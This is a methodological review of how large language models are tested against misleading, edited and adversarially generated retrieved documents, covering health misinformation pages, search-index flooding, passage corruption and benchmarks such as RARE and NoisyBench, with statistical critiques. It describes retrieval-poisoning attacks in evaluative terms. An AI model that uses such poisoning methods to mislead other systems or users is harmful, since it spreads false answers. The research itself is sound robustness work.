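The generated documents came from an earlier project on attacking search engines. Some are rewrites or paraphrases of harmful pages, and others invert the facts in helpful ones. A language model wrote the rest, either after seeing examples of harmful text or from only the question and the wrong answer it was told to support (the "liar" method). Each prompt contained one document. A second model judged whether the reply took the right position on the treatment.

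The table shows the percentage of replies that took the right position on neutrally worded questions, averaged over the six tested models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model).

| Document in the prompt | COVID-19 (2020) | Other health (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| Helpful, written by people | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| Harmful, written by people | 66.7 | 37.3 |
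| Harmful page, rewritten | 80.3 | 56.7 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 76.6 | 57.6 |
| Helpful page, facts inverted | 75.0 | 33.2 |
| Generated from harmful examples on other questions | 55.0 | 19.6 |
| Generated from harmful examples on the same question | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Generated from the question alone ("liar") | 21.3 | 2.0 |

The effects had the same direction in natural and synthetic tests, with helpful pages raising the average and every kind of harmful page lowering it, but their size differed widely. On the 2021 questions, almost no replies were correct with a liar document, while more than a third were correct with a harmful page written by a person. A developer who tested only with liar documents would greatly overestimate the damage from the harmful pages in this collection.

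Other generated documents misled models less than the real ones did. The rewrites were supposed to preserve the harmful position, yet on the 2021 questions models answered correctly about 19 percentage points more often with them than with human-written pages. Amirshahi and colleagues say that rewrites inherit the limitations of the original text. This may explain why rewrites mislead models less than liar documents do, but not why they mislead them less than the originals. The rewriting model may have softened some claims or restored some facts. The two sets also have different numbers of documents per question, so their averages weight some questions differently.

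Inverting the facts in a helpful page came closest to the effect of natural misinformation on the 2021 questions, within about four points. On the COVID-19 questions, it lowered accuracy by about eight points less than natural misinformation did. The subject of the question made a much larger difference, since accuracy with human-written harmful pages was 29 points higher for COVID-19 than for other treatments.

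Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models especially carefully on COVID-19 misinformation. Differences between the harmful pages could also explain the gap, since the 2020 pages came from news sites and the 2021 pages from a broad web crawl. But the liar documents, which were not based on either set of pages, show a similar 19-point gap. This makes it more likely that the gap comes from what the models know about the subject, or from how easy its false claims are to refute.

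With no documents, each model answered only 22 or 27 neutral questions, so one reply changes its score by about four points. The small number of questions also limits the other results, because many documents address the same question and the models' errors on them are therefore not independent.

### Mixed pages and the user's own assumptions

Real searches rarely return a single page. On the 2021 questions, with wording that already leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 took the right position in 1.7% of cases when it received only a liar document. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if it came first and 45.0% if it came second. The synthetic tests with both gold and false passages show the same benefit from some true evidence.

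To imitate conventional retrieval, the researchers also used a reranker to choose the top ten segments from all the documents. On neutral questions, GPT-4.1 then answered correctly in only 24.9% of cases for COVID-19 and 13.0% for other treatments. But the corpus was not natural, because the researchers had added six generated documents for every helpful one. Adversarial documents made up 77–79% of the collection, and the reranker raised the share to 92–94%. The low scores show what may happen after someone floods an index, but they would poorly predict results from a search of ordinary health sites.

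The benchmark includes questions that assume an answer, which people often ask but most benchmarks leave out. For example, a user might say that their doctor recommended a treatment and ask how it works. On the 2021 questions, GPT-4.1 with no documents scored 88.9% with neutral wording and 66.7% when the wording assumed the wrong answer. A helpful page raised the lower score to 93.0%. The paper reports that the types of wording ranked in the same order for every model and condition, but its tables contain exceptions. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with misleading wording than with supportive wording when it read rewritten harmful pages.

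*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a master's thesis (Amirshahi, 2026), adds a second study, which tests five models on scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours that journalists had investigated. Models often reversed their verdicts when given evidence for the opposite verdict. The order of documents also affected them, though it had made little difference in the health study. In both studies, documents generated from scratch did more damage than naturally occurring harmful text.

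The thesis also concludes that helpful evidence can hide differences between models while adversarial evidence exposes them. The health results support this only when the attack is not too strong. With Liar documents, the six models' scores spanned 17 points on COVID-19 questions, but on the 2021 questions all six scored between 0.4% and 4.4%, so the attack was too strong to help rank them.

### The same models on altered documents and real searches

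*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scored nine models on both altered documents and real search results. Its corpus contains more than 400 recent company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. GPT-4.1 extracts facts from these documents, and software links the facts into questions that need one or more passages to answer. The pipeline can make new questions as new reports appear, which keeps models from relying on memorised answers. The benchmark has 48,322 questions, and the experiments use about 6,000.

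The researchers alter the question with typos, synonyms, changed grammar or irrelevant additions. They either delete the answer from the gold passage or have a language model translate the passage into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer. For the realistic condition, three neural retrievers each supply their top three passages.

To get credit, a model that can answer a question closed-book must still answer correctly whatever the passages contain, while one that cannot must find the answer in the passages or reply that there is no such information. However, the prompt instructs the model to answer strictly from the passages and to decline if they are unrelated to the question. Suppose a model can give a company's sales closed-book and receives a passage without the figure. It loses credit if it declines, although the prompt seems to require that. The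 score therefore mixes robustness with a tendency to depart from the instruction, as some of the false-passage tests do.

Seven of the nine models scored higher with real search results than with altered documents. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.576 with real search results and 0.438 with altered documents. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worse with real search results, although Zeng and colleagues call document changes the weakest point regardless of the model. Altering the questions harmed all nine models less than altering the documents did.

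The models' ranking on altered documents poorly predicted their ranking on real searches. Llama 3.1 70B ranked first with altered documents but seventh with retrieved ones, while GPT-4.1-nano ranked last with altered documents but sixth with retrieved ones. Across the nine models, the rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The document score, as defined, also seems to include the real search results as one kind of alteration. If so, the two scores share some data, and altered documents alone might predict the ranking on real searches even less well.

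The health study gives a more mixed answer. These are the percentages of right positions with harmful pages written by people and with fact-inverted pages, again for neutral questions:

| Model | 2020, by people | 2020, inverted | 2021, by people | 2021, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 37.7 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.2 | 75.7 | 36.0 | 31.0 |
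| Phi-4 | 63.7 | 74.1 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 62.0 | 74.1 | 33.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9 | 64.3 | 38.3 | 27.9 |

For COVID-19, the models ranked in almost exactly the same order with inverted pages as with natural ones, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For the other treatments, the correlation was −0.2. The DeepSeek model came last with natural pages and first with inverted ones, while Llama fell from second to last. However, the natural-page scores for these treatments span less than ten points, and each has a margin of error of about seven, so much of that order could be due to chance.

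Chance could explain RARE's weak correlation as well. With nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a result of 0.25 is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The two studies also compare different things. The health study puts a false document in every prompt, written by a person or by software, so it tests the effect of the text's realism. RARE compares damaged gold passages with search results, which changes both the number of passages and their usefulness.

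## Which controls make clean, noisy and adversarial conditions comparable?

When two conditions differ in several ways at once, a change in accuracy has several possible causes. Fasolino's experiment shows how easily this can happen by accident. Fasolino found faults in the first version, reran it and withdrew several claims. The corrected paper, from September 2026, describes the faults and the new results.

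The model is Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a laptop, and the questions are about facts covered by FEVER. A retriever supplies three passages, and software edits some of them by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation. The model answers once with the original passages and once with the edited ones.

### A baseline with one corrupted passage

In the first version, Fasolino set the corruption level as a share p of the k retrieved passages. The software converted it into a number of passages m:

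m = max(1, floor(k · p))

The floor function rounds down, and max(1, …) replaces anything below 1 with 1. With k = 3, the four levels work out as follows:

| Intended share p | floor(3p) | Passages to corrupt (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

The formula never gives zero, so the condition labelled uncorrupted had one passage marked for corruption, and the first two levels were the same.

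The replies showed signs of this. In the supposedly clean condition, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", which it could only have read in an edited passage. It also answered correctly in 115 of 147 runs with the original passages but only 102 with the supposedly unchanged ones. A reviewer thought this gap was too large to be random and asked for an investigation into its cause.

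A contaminated baseline makes corruption look less harmful. Accuracy at the highest corruption level was 43.5%, which is 25.9 points below the contaminated baseline (69.4%) but 34.4 points below accuracy with the original passages (77.9%). Fasolino withdrew the larger figure because it mixes the effect of the attack with a gap between two sets of replies. But corruption had caused most or all of that gap, so the larger figure is probably closer to the total effect.

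In the rerun, the experimenter sets the number of passages directly. When that number is zero, the software checks that the two prompts are identical and generates the two replies in random order. Over 147 such pairs, the model was correct 115 times with one copy of the prompt and 114 times with the other. Its replies matched word for word in only 88.4% of pairs, because the settings allowed some randomness. Testing with no passages therefore also measures how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same.

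### Requested and applied dose

The rerun also logged every edit, which exposed a second fault. A program can change a number only in a passage that contains one. When Fasolino asked for edits to all three passages, this is what the software managed:

| Edit | Average number of passages edited | Cases with all three edited |
|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 1.59 | 29% |
| Number swap | 1.31 | 6% |
| Negation | 1.92 | 37% |

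Fasolino's first version ranked name swaps as the most harmful edit and negation as the least, but each type of edit had reached a different number of passages. In the rerun, the flip rates were 40.1% for name swaps, 37.4% for number swaps and 26.6% for negation. Pairing the results by question reduced the gap between name swaps and negation from 13.5 points to 7.5, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 16.3. No question had both three name swaps and three number swaps, and only five had both three name swaps and three negations. This was too little data to compare the edits at equal numbers of edited passages, so Fasolino withdrew the ranking.

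Hong and colleagues' swaps also changed fewer documents than requested. The amount of misleading text can also vary unnoticed when software draws it at random. In Liu's test, randomly drawn competing statements sometimes gave the river in the question a second code. Between 42% and 48% of the 512-token prompts had no such conflict, while prompts of 32,768 tokens had about 50 on average. Liu counted the conflicts afterwards by regenerating each prompt from its random seed. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models scored 97–100% without a conflict and 25–52% with one, so an average over all the prompts would have hidden this difference.

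Fasolino's repaired results use the applied dose, the number of passages that the software actually edited:

| Passages edited | Flip rate, % (95% interval) | Abstention, % | Adoption, % | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 (0.0–1.3) | 31.3 | 0.0 | 418 |
| One | 35.7 (25.0–47.6) | 34.8 | 10.8 | 511 |
| Two | 54.0 (40.1–66.5) | 46.0 | 23.5 | 289 |
| Three | 72.0 (51.5–92.0) | 62.9 | 15.2 | 105 |

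The first row covers cases in which the software looked for something to edit and found nothing. The jump from 0.4% to 35.7% is strong evidence that false text changes answers. The rise from one passage to three is harder to interpret, because the number of passages edited depended on what the passages contained and was not randomly assigned.

The abstention column shows that the questions in each row differed. The model abstained in 31.3% of cases where nothing was edited, compared with only 12.2% of runs when it received clean passages for the full set of questions. Passages with nothing to edit were apparently also less informative. The flip rate partly corrects for this because it counts only answers that were correct to begin with, but those answers may still differ in how easily false text can change them.

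The mix of edit types also changed with the number of edits. Judging by the success rates above, about half of the 105 cases with three edits must be negations, and only about nine must be number swaps. The larger share of negations helped lower adoption from 23.5% to 15.2%, a fall that Fasolino attributes to more frequent refusals. The scorer recorded adoption in only 1.1% of all negation cases, partly because a negation adds no new name or number for the model to repeat. Refusals may still have contributed, since adoption of swapped names also fell, from 38% to 14%.

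The number of edited passages may also matter because more edits are more likely to hit the evidence. If only one of the three passages contained the answer, editing it caused a flip 72% of the time, and other edits did nothing, then editing one, two or three passages at random would give flip rates of 24%, 48% and 72%. The observed rates of 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% are not far from these. Recording whether each edit changed the answer text would show how much of the increase comes from repeating false claims.

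*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) controls for question selection by comparing conditions on the same editable questions. The software could make a clean swap for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA, and these questions were easier than the rest. With gold passages, exact-match accuracy was 22.6 points higher on the editable Natural Questions items and 10.7 points higher on the HotpotQA ones. Comparing false passages on the editable questions with missing evidence on all 500 would therefore have mixed the effect of the passages with the difference in question difficulty.

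Three small models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. With five distracting passages, they answered at most 1% of the editable questions. When an altered gold passage replaced one distractor, they answered 41.6% on average. Both prompts had five passages in random order, so the altered passage probably caused the increase.

Setiawan's data are less suited to measuring how much a false passage lowers accuracy. In the clean condition, the software repeated the gold passages until they filled all five places, while the misleading prompts contained only one altered passage. A clean prompt with one unaltered gold passage among four distracting ones would be a better match for the misleading prompts.

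### What closed-book and irrelevant-passage controls add

Fasolino ran each of three further conditions 147 times:

| Condition | Correct, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieved passages | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| Closed-book | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Retrieval lowered accuracy by about six points. The model answered eight questions correctly closed-book but not with retrieved passages, and the search had missed the evidence for these questions. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers closed-book but replied "Not enough information" with passages.

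The closed-book result shows that the model could answer most of the questions without passages, so the instruction is a more likely explanation for the score of 0% than a lack of knowledge. The instruction restricted the model to the passages, which meant it was supposed to refuse when they were irrelevant.

The closed-book prompt had a different instruction, so the six-point difference may come from the passages, the instruction or both. Rerunning the irrelevant passages with an instruction that lets the model answer from memory would help separate the two effects. If accuracy returned to about 84%, the instruction would explain nearly all of the drop to zero.

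Fasolino concludes that passages replace parametric knowledge under the strict instruction, so the model does not weigh false passages against what it already knows. This fits the irrelevant-passage result, but the evidence on false passages is weaker. When the software had edited all three passages, 28% of the initially correct answers were still correct. Some edits may have left the answer intact, or the model may have used its parametric knowledge despite the instruction.

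*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an instruction directly. Six open models answered multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Some passages were true but about the wrong year, place or entity, like the report on Gurnah's prize. Given such a passage on questions they had answered correctly closed-book, the models answered correctly 56.8% of the time and abstained 12.2% of the time. When they were told to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain, correct answers fell to 7.0% and abstention rose to 77.9%. The instruction also lowered accuracy with the gold passage alone from 98.7% to 91.3%. Differences this large between instructions could easily hide an effect of the passages or be mistaken for one.

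A closed-book control can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. In a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues found that false passages misled models on 71.1% of the questions the models had answered correctly once without passages. They then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. This removed more than a third of the questions, and the rate fell to 55.3%. The stricter selection probably removed guesses, which a passage can easily change.

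### A paired test, worked through

Each run in Fasolino's experiment yields a pair of replies to the same question. For the faulty baseline, the 147 pairs divide as follows:

| | Correct with "unchanged" passages | Wrong with "unchanged" passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with original passages | 101 | 14 |
| Wrong with original passages | 1 | 31 |

In 132 pairs, the result was the same both times. Of the 15 that changed, 14 went from correct to wrong and one from wrong to correct. If the two prompts were equivalent, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 15 tosses is

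p = 2 × (1 + 15) / 2^15 = 32 / 32,768 ≈ 0.001

There is one way to get no changes in the rarer direction and 15 ways to get exactly one. The factor of 2 adds the equally uneven splits in the opposite direction. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. In the repaired zero-dose control, only one pair changed, so p = 1.

An unpaired comparison would not have found the difference statistically significant. If the accuracies of 78.2% and 69.4% are treated as separate samples, their difference of 8.8 points has a standard error of about 5.1 points and a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Pairing is more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, and the argument also applies to one model in two conditions.

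The exact McNemar test is somewhat cautious. In simulations from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, its false alarm rate was barely above 3% at a 5% threshold, even with 100 pairs. The mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, came closer to 5%.

### Repeated runs of one question

That caution cannot correct for repeated questions. The 15 changes are runs, which may come from far fewer questions. The 147 runs come from 49 entries, each tested with three kinds of edit, and those entries contain only 37 distinct questions. If a false passage about the Eiffel Tower misleads the model once, a similar passage will probably mislead it again, but McNemar's test treats the second error as independent evidence.

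Suppose, for example, that the 14 harmful changes came from only five questions, four that changed three times and one that changed twice, and that the single beneficial change came from a sixth. Counting each question once gives five harmful changes and one beneficial change, which raises p from 0.001 to 0.22.

Counting this way discards the information that some questions changed in every run. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers with those of their relatives, used an adjusted test for the same problem. Applied to questions, its formula is

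χ² = [Σ (b − c)/n]² / Σ [(b − c)/n]²

For each question, b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction and n is the number of paired runs, and the sums are over all questions. With three pairs per question, the invented example gives χ² ≈ 4.1 and p ≈ 0.04, although the approximation is rough because so few questions change. The fault in Fasolino's formula is visible in the formula itself, so it is certain whatever the p-value, but 0.001 probably overstates the statistical evidence.

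Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating related measurements as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%. Language-model tests are equally vulnerable to it. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points when grouping questions by passage and 0.44 when treating each question as independent.

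Repeated runs can still make a result more precise, up to a limit. Miller's formula for the variance of an average score can be written as

variance = (V + W/K) / n

where n is the number of distinct questions, K is the number of replies to each, V is the variation between questions and W is the variation among replies to the same question. Repeating questions reduces only W/K. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited repeats remove only two thirds of the variance. Adding questions reduces both parts.

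Fasolino computed 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the 37 question texts, keeping all runs of each question together. Wang and colleagues did the same with their 959 questions, keeping related questions together in 489 groups. Keeping runs together avoids false precision, but it does not make 37 questions representative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard large-sample intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Even with resampling, the interval for three edited passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

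The experiment is also limited to one compressed 8B model, one retriever and three passages per prompt. Fasolino wrote ten of the passages in the index, and the retriever often selected them. No human readers checked the software's judgements of correctness and adoption.

### Length, number and order

Fasolino's software edits passages in place, so their number and order stay the same and their length barely changes. Adding or removing passages makes number, order and length harder to control.

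In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the amount of text the same. They started with 20 documents per question and removed distracting ones. After each removal, they lengthened the remaining documents with text from the same Wikipedia articles, keeping the evidence in about the same position. Most models scored 5–10% better with fewer documents, although Qwen2 changed little. Length alone therefore cannot explain the harm from many documents. But the prompts with fewer documents also drew on fewer articles, so the added text may have been easier to ignore than the documents it replaced.

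Filler can affect the results, so it needs its own check. Liu recommends using readable neutral text in the same positions instead of masked tokens, which were themselves harmful.

Shortening a prompt can remove evidence. According to *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), this may be why some tests found that shorter prompts hurt performance. Cutting text from the middle lowered scores, but removing only distracting text until the prompt was a quarter of its original length raised the score of Anthropic's Haiku model on a long-document test from 0.196 to 0.279.

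The order of passages can matter as much as their content. Wang and colleagues gave models a gold passage and a false one that differed only in the answer. The false passage misled the models on 3.9% of questions when the gold passage came first and on 38.1% when the false passage came first. A benchmark that used only one order could have produced either figure. The passages followed the question in these prompts, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and the test cannot separate the effect of being first from the effect of being closest.

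### A minimal design

The following design tests each question with seven versions of the prompt, called arms. Every arm except the first two has five passages with the same total length. The gold passage's position is chosen at random for each question and stays the same across that question's arms. In the table, "all five" means length, passage count, gold position, instruction and output limit.

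| Arm | Passages | What it holds fixed | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | Instruction that allows memory, output limit | The model fails with bad passages because it doesn't know the answer |
| Gold alone | Gold | Instruction, output limit | The model fails in longer prompts because it can't use the gold passage at all |
| Gold with filler | Gold, four random | All five | Extra text accounts for the losses in the distracting and false arms |
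| Zero-dose repeat | Same prompt, after the editing software has run with a dose of zero | All five, and every word | A software fault or random variation in replies caused the difference |
| Distracting | Gold, four distracting | All five | The model fails because the evidence is missing |
| No evidence | Five random | Length, passage count, instruction, output limit | Wrong answers in the false arm come only from losing the gold passage |
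| False | Gold with its answer changed, four random | All five, with the false passage in the gold position | The passage's style, length or position caused the error |

Experimenters should run each of the six arms that include passages twice, once telling the model to use only the passages and once also allowing it to use memory. They should compare the closed-book arm only with the runs that allow memory. The output limit must leave room for a full answer, since a 15-token limit once made random passages appear to help.

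Before running the model, builders should keep only the questions for which every planned edit works, so that the applied dose matches the requested dose. They should also log whether each edit changed the answer and report how many questions they dropped. A study of conflicting passages needs two more arms that contain both the gold and false passages, one arm for each order. A study of dose needs several editable passages per question that contain the answer, and should test every question at every dose.

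The number of distinct questions needed depends on the size of the effect. If corruption turns 10% of answers from correct to wrong and 5% from wrong to correct, a paired test needs about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the net loss at the usual 5% significance level. Fasolino's rerun produced 1,911 replies to 37 questions. The same number of replies would cover 273 questions in all seven arms under one instruction, or 147 questions under both.

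## How should models be compared across conditions?

A test with several conditions gives each model several scores. To say which of two models is more robust, a reader has to reduce these scores to one or two figures, and the answer can depend on which figures the reader chooses.

### Six scores from the same answers

Suppose a model answers n questions twice, once with clean passages and once with corrupted ones. Let C be the questions it answers correctly with clean passages, N those it answers correctly after corruption, and D those on which it repeats the planted answer. If |C| is the number of questions in C, the usual scores are

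accuracy under corruption = |N| / n

absolute drop = (|C| − |N|) / n

relative drop = (|C| − |N|) / |C|

flip rate = |C but not N| / |C|

adoption rate = |both C and D| / |C|

worst-condition accuracy = lowest accuracy in any condition tested

Suppose two invented models are tested on the same 100 questions. Model A answers 90 correctly with clean passages. Adding a false passage makes it fail on 27 of these, each time with the planted answer, but it also gets three of the questions it had missed right by chance, for a total of 66. Model B answers 50 correctly with clean passages. Adding the false passage makes it fail on 20 of these, giving the planted answer on five and abstaining on 15. Because its output is erratic, it also gets 15 of the questions it had missed right, for a total of 45. In a separate condition with distracting passages, A answers 40 correctly and B answers 42.

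| Score | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the false passage | 66% | 45% | A |
| Absolute drop | 24 points | 5 points | B |
| Relative drop | 26.7% | 10% | B |
| Flip rate | 30% | 40% | A |
| Adoption rate | 30% | 10% | B |
| Worst-condition accuracy | 40% | 42% | B |

The relative drop subtracts newly correct answers from lost ones, while the flip rate counts only the losses, so B looks stable by relative drop but fragile by flip rate.

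Someone choosing a model for a product should usually start with accuracy under corruption, because it gives the share of users who get a right answer, provided the test resembles the product's own documents. A small drop in accuracy is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would show no drop. Adoption matters more when a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. Worst-condition accuracy is comparable only between models tested in the same conditions, because adding a condition can lower it but never raise it.

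A drop should also be reported with its baseline score. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, measures the relative drop from a prompt without documents to one with documents that lack the answer. The drop was 30–40% at first and 10% after training on questions with irrelevant context. A 10% drop could be a fall from 60% to 54% or from 20% to 18%. Because the baseline prompt has no documents, the figure is not comparable with a drop from clean passages.

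### Flip rates cover different questions

Each model's flip rate is calculated over its own set C, so different models are scored on different questions. Suppose that false passages flip 10% of any model's correct answers to easy questions and 50% of its correct answers to hard ones. A strong model that answers 50 easy and 40 hard questions correctly loses 5 + 20 = 25 of 90, a flip rate of 28%. A weak model that answers 40 easy and 10 hard questions correctly loses 4 + 5 = 9 of 50, or 18%. The weak model looks more robust, although both are equally easy to mislead on questions of the same difficulty.

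*DRNOISE* (2026) provides a real case by testing research agents, which are language models that run their own searches and read the results over several rounds. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must combine records to get the answer, for example to find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The noisy condition adds one ordinary-looking document that names a different supplier. The relative drops below are calculated from the published averages of three runs.

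| Model | Clean, % | Noisy, % | Absolute drop, points | Relative drop, % | Adoption, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 70.3 | 73 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 81 | 80.4 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 99 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 87.7 | 99 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 56 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than Gemini 3.5 Flash but did worse on every other score. Qwen3-32B had the smallest drops and the lowest adoption rate, but it answered only 5.7% of the noisy tasks correctly. *DRNOISE* warns against reading Qwen3-32B's small absolute drop as robustness, and the model's adoption rate is based on about 13 tasks per run.

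The same problem affects comparisons between search methods. With a neural retriever, GPT-5.4 solved 81 clean tasks and adopted the false answer on 68 of them (84%). With keyword search, it solved only 23 and adopted the false answer on all of them. The paper does not conclude that keyword search makes the agent easier to mislead, because the two rates cover different tasks.

One solution is to use a paired test to compare two models only on the questions that both answered correctly with clean passages. If one of the models is Qwen3-32B, this would leave at most about 13 questions, which would probably be among the easiest. A study should therefore also publish each model's result on every question, so that readers can calculate whichever score they need.

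### Ceilings and floors

Yang and colleagues report clean scores in *RAGStress* that are all 98.6% or higher. These scores are little help in choosing a model because of a ceiling effect, meaning that when nearly all answers are correct, a better model has little room to score higher.

Drops in accuracy are also harder to interpret near the ceiling. A model that falls from 99% to 95% and one that falls from 60% to 56% both lose four points, but the first makes five times as many errors as before, while the second makes only 10% more.

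If a model answers hardly any questions correctly, its accuracy cannot fall much. For example, *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions chosen because searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.6% on 254 of these questions and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Pham and colleagues count this as evidence that size does not consistently improve performance, but the difference is only four questions.

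### Gains and losses that cancel out

A stable average can hide many changed answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before exam and trivia questions, with no retrieved passages. For each question i, they estimated how much the added text changed the probability of a correct answer, Δ(i). They used 20 replies without the text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. Their two measures are

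instability = mean over i of |Δ(i)|

worst-tail degradation = mean loss over the 10% of questions with the largest losses

If ten questions out of 100 become 30 points easier and ten become 30 points harder, the average change is zero, even though instability is 6% and worst-tail degradation is 30%.

Even a model that ignored the added text would score above zero on both measures, because replies vary by chance and the second measure selects the unluckiest questions. To estimate this effect, the researchers repeatedly drew two groups of replies produced without added text and compared them as if one group had been produced with it. They subtracted the average results of these comparisons from the scores.

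After this correction, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points on the MMLU-Pro exam, but its worst-tail degradation was 26.2%. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.6 points, with a worst-tail degradation of 47.3%. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with a slight average gain and a worst-tail degradation of 10.0%. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so builders cannot use one model's results to identify which questions are fragile for other models.

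These prompts contained no evidence, so the figures may not apply to RAG, but a RAG benchmark could use the same measures. Cao and colleagues' no-degradation rate is also calculated question by question, so it avoids the same cancellation.

### NoisyBench

The problems with drops and averages both appear in NoisyBench, a benchmark published by Lee and colleagues in January 2026. It covers 11 datasets in four areas: retrieval, reasoning, alignment (including a test of social bias) and tool use. Each of its 2,766 questions appears in four settings: with no added text, random documents, random chat histories or hard negatives. Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models.

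Its headline is a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models, which Lee and colleagues repeat in the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference. For retrieval, the scores with no added text and with hard negatives show a more varied picture:

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
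| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and less than two on SealQA, while gpt-oss-120b lost about five on MultihopRAG and 23 on SealQA. Because each model's losses differed so much between the datasets, no single figure for "robustness to hard negatives" describes either model.

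SealQA's hard negatives can lower accuracy. Pham and colleagues collected them from Google results, including pages from before 2023, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove any from which a model could infer the answer. With the gold document next to the question, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.0% with 12 hard negatives and 3.9% with 30. The questions are hard even without distractors. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% and DeepSeek-R1 49.2% when given only the gold documents.

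The large MultihopRAG losses may not come entirely from the models. The two models that held up, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, are also the two that Lee and colleagues ran through the same outside provider, so their prompts may have been processed differently. The paper also reports two scores for what it describes as the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model on MultihopRAG with hard negatives: 28.0 in the main table and 61.0 before training in the table of training results.

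The scoring rule also affects how large a loss looks. Most datasets are scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, with k set to eight unless the original benchmark defines it. If noise lowers the chance of success on each independent attempt from 50% to 30%, pass@8 falls only from 99.6% to 94.2%. TauBench, which tests customer-service tasks with tools, instead requires all k attempts to succeed. With four attempts, the same drop in per-attempt success would lower the score from 6.3% to 0.8%.

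### Recomputing the headline

The paper averages the 11 scores with a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

The harmonic mean is calculated from the reciprocals of the scores, so one score near zero can outweigh all the others. The 80.6% drop was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a larger one's output. Its score on TauBench's retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which is 72% of the 1.74 total for all 11 scores. Without the retail tasks, the model's harmonic mean falls by 51%.

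Ordinary (arithmetic) means of the published scores give smaller drops for every model:

| Model | Mean, no added text | Mean, hard negatives | Drop, % | Published drop, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 28.9 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 24.7 | 34.2 |
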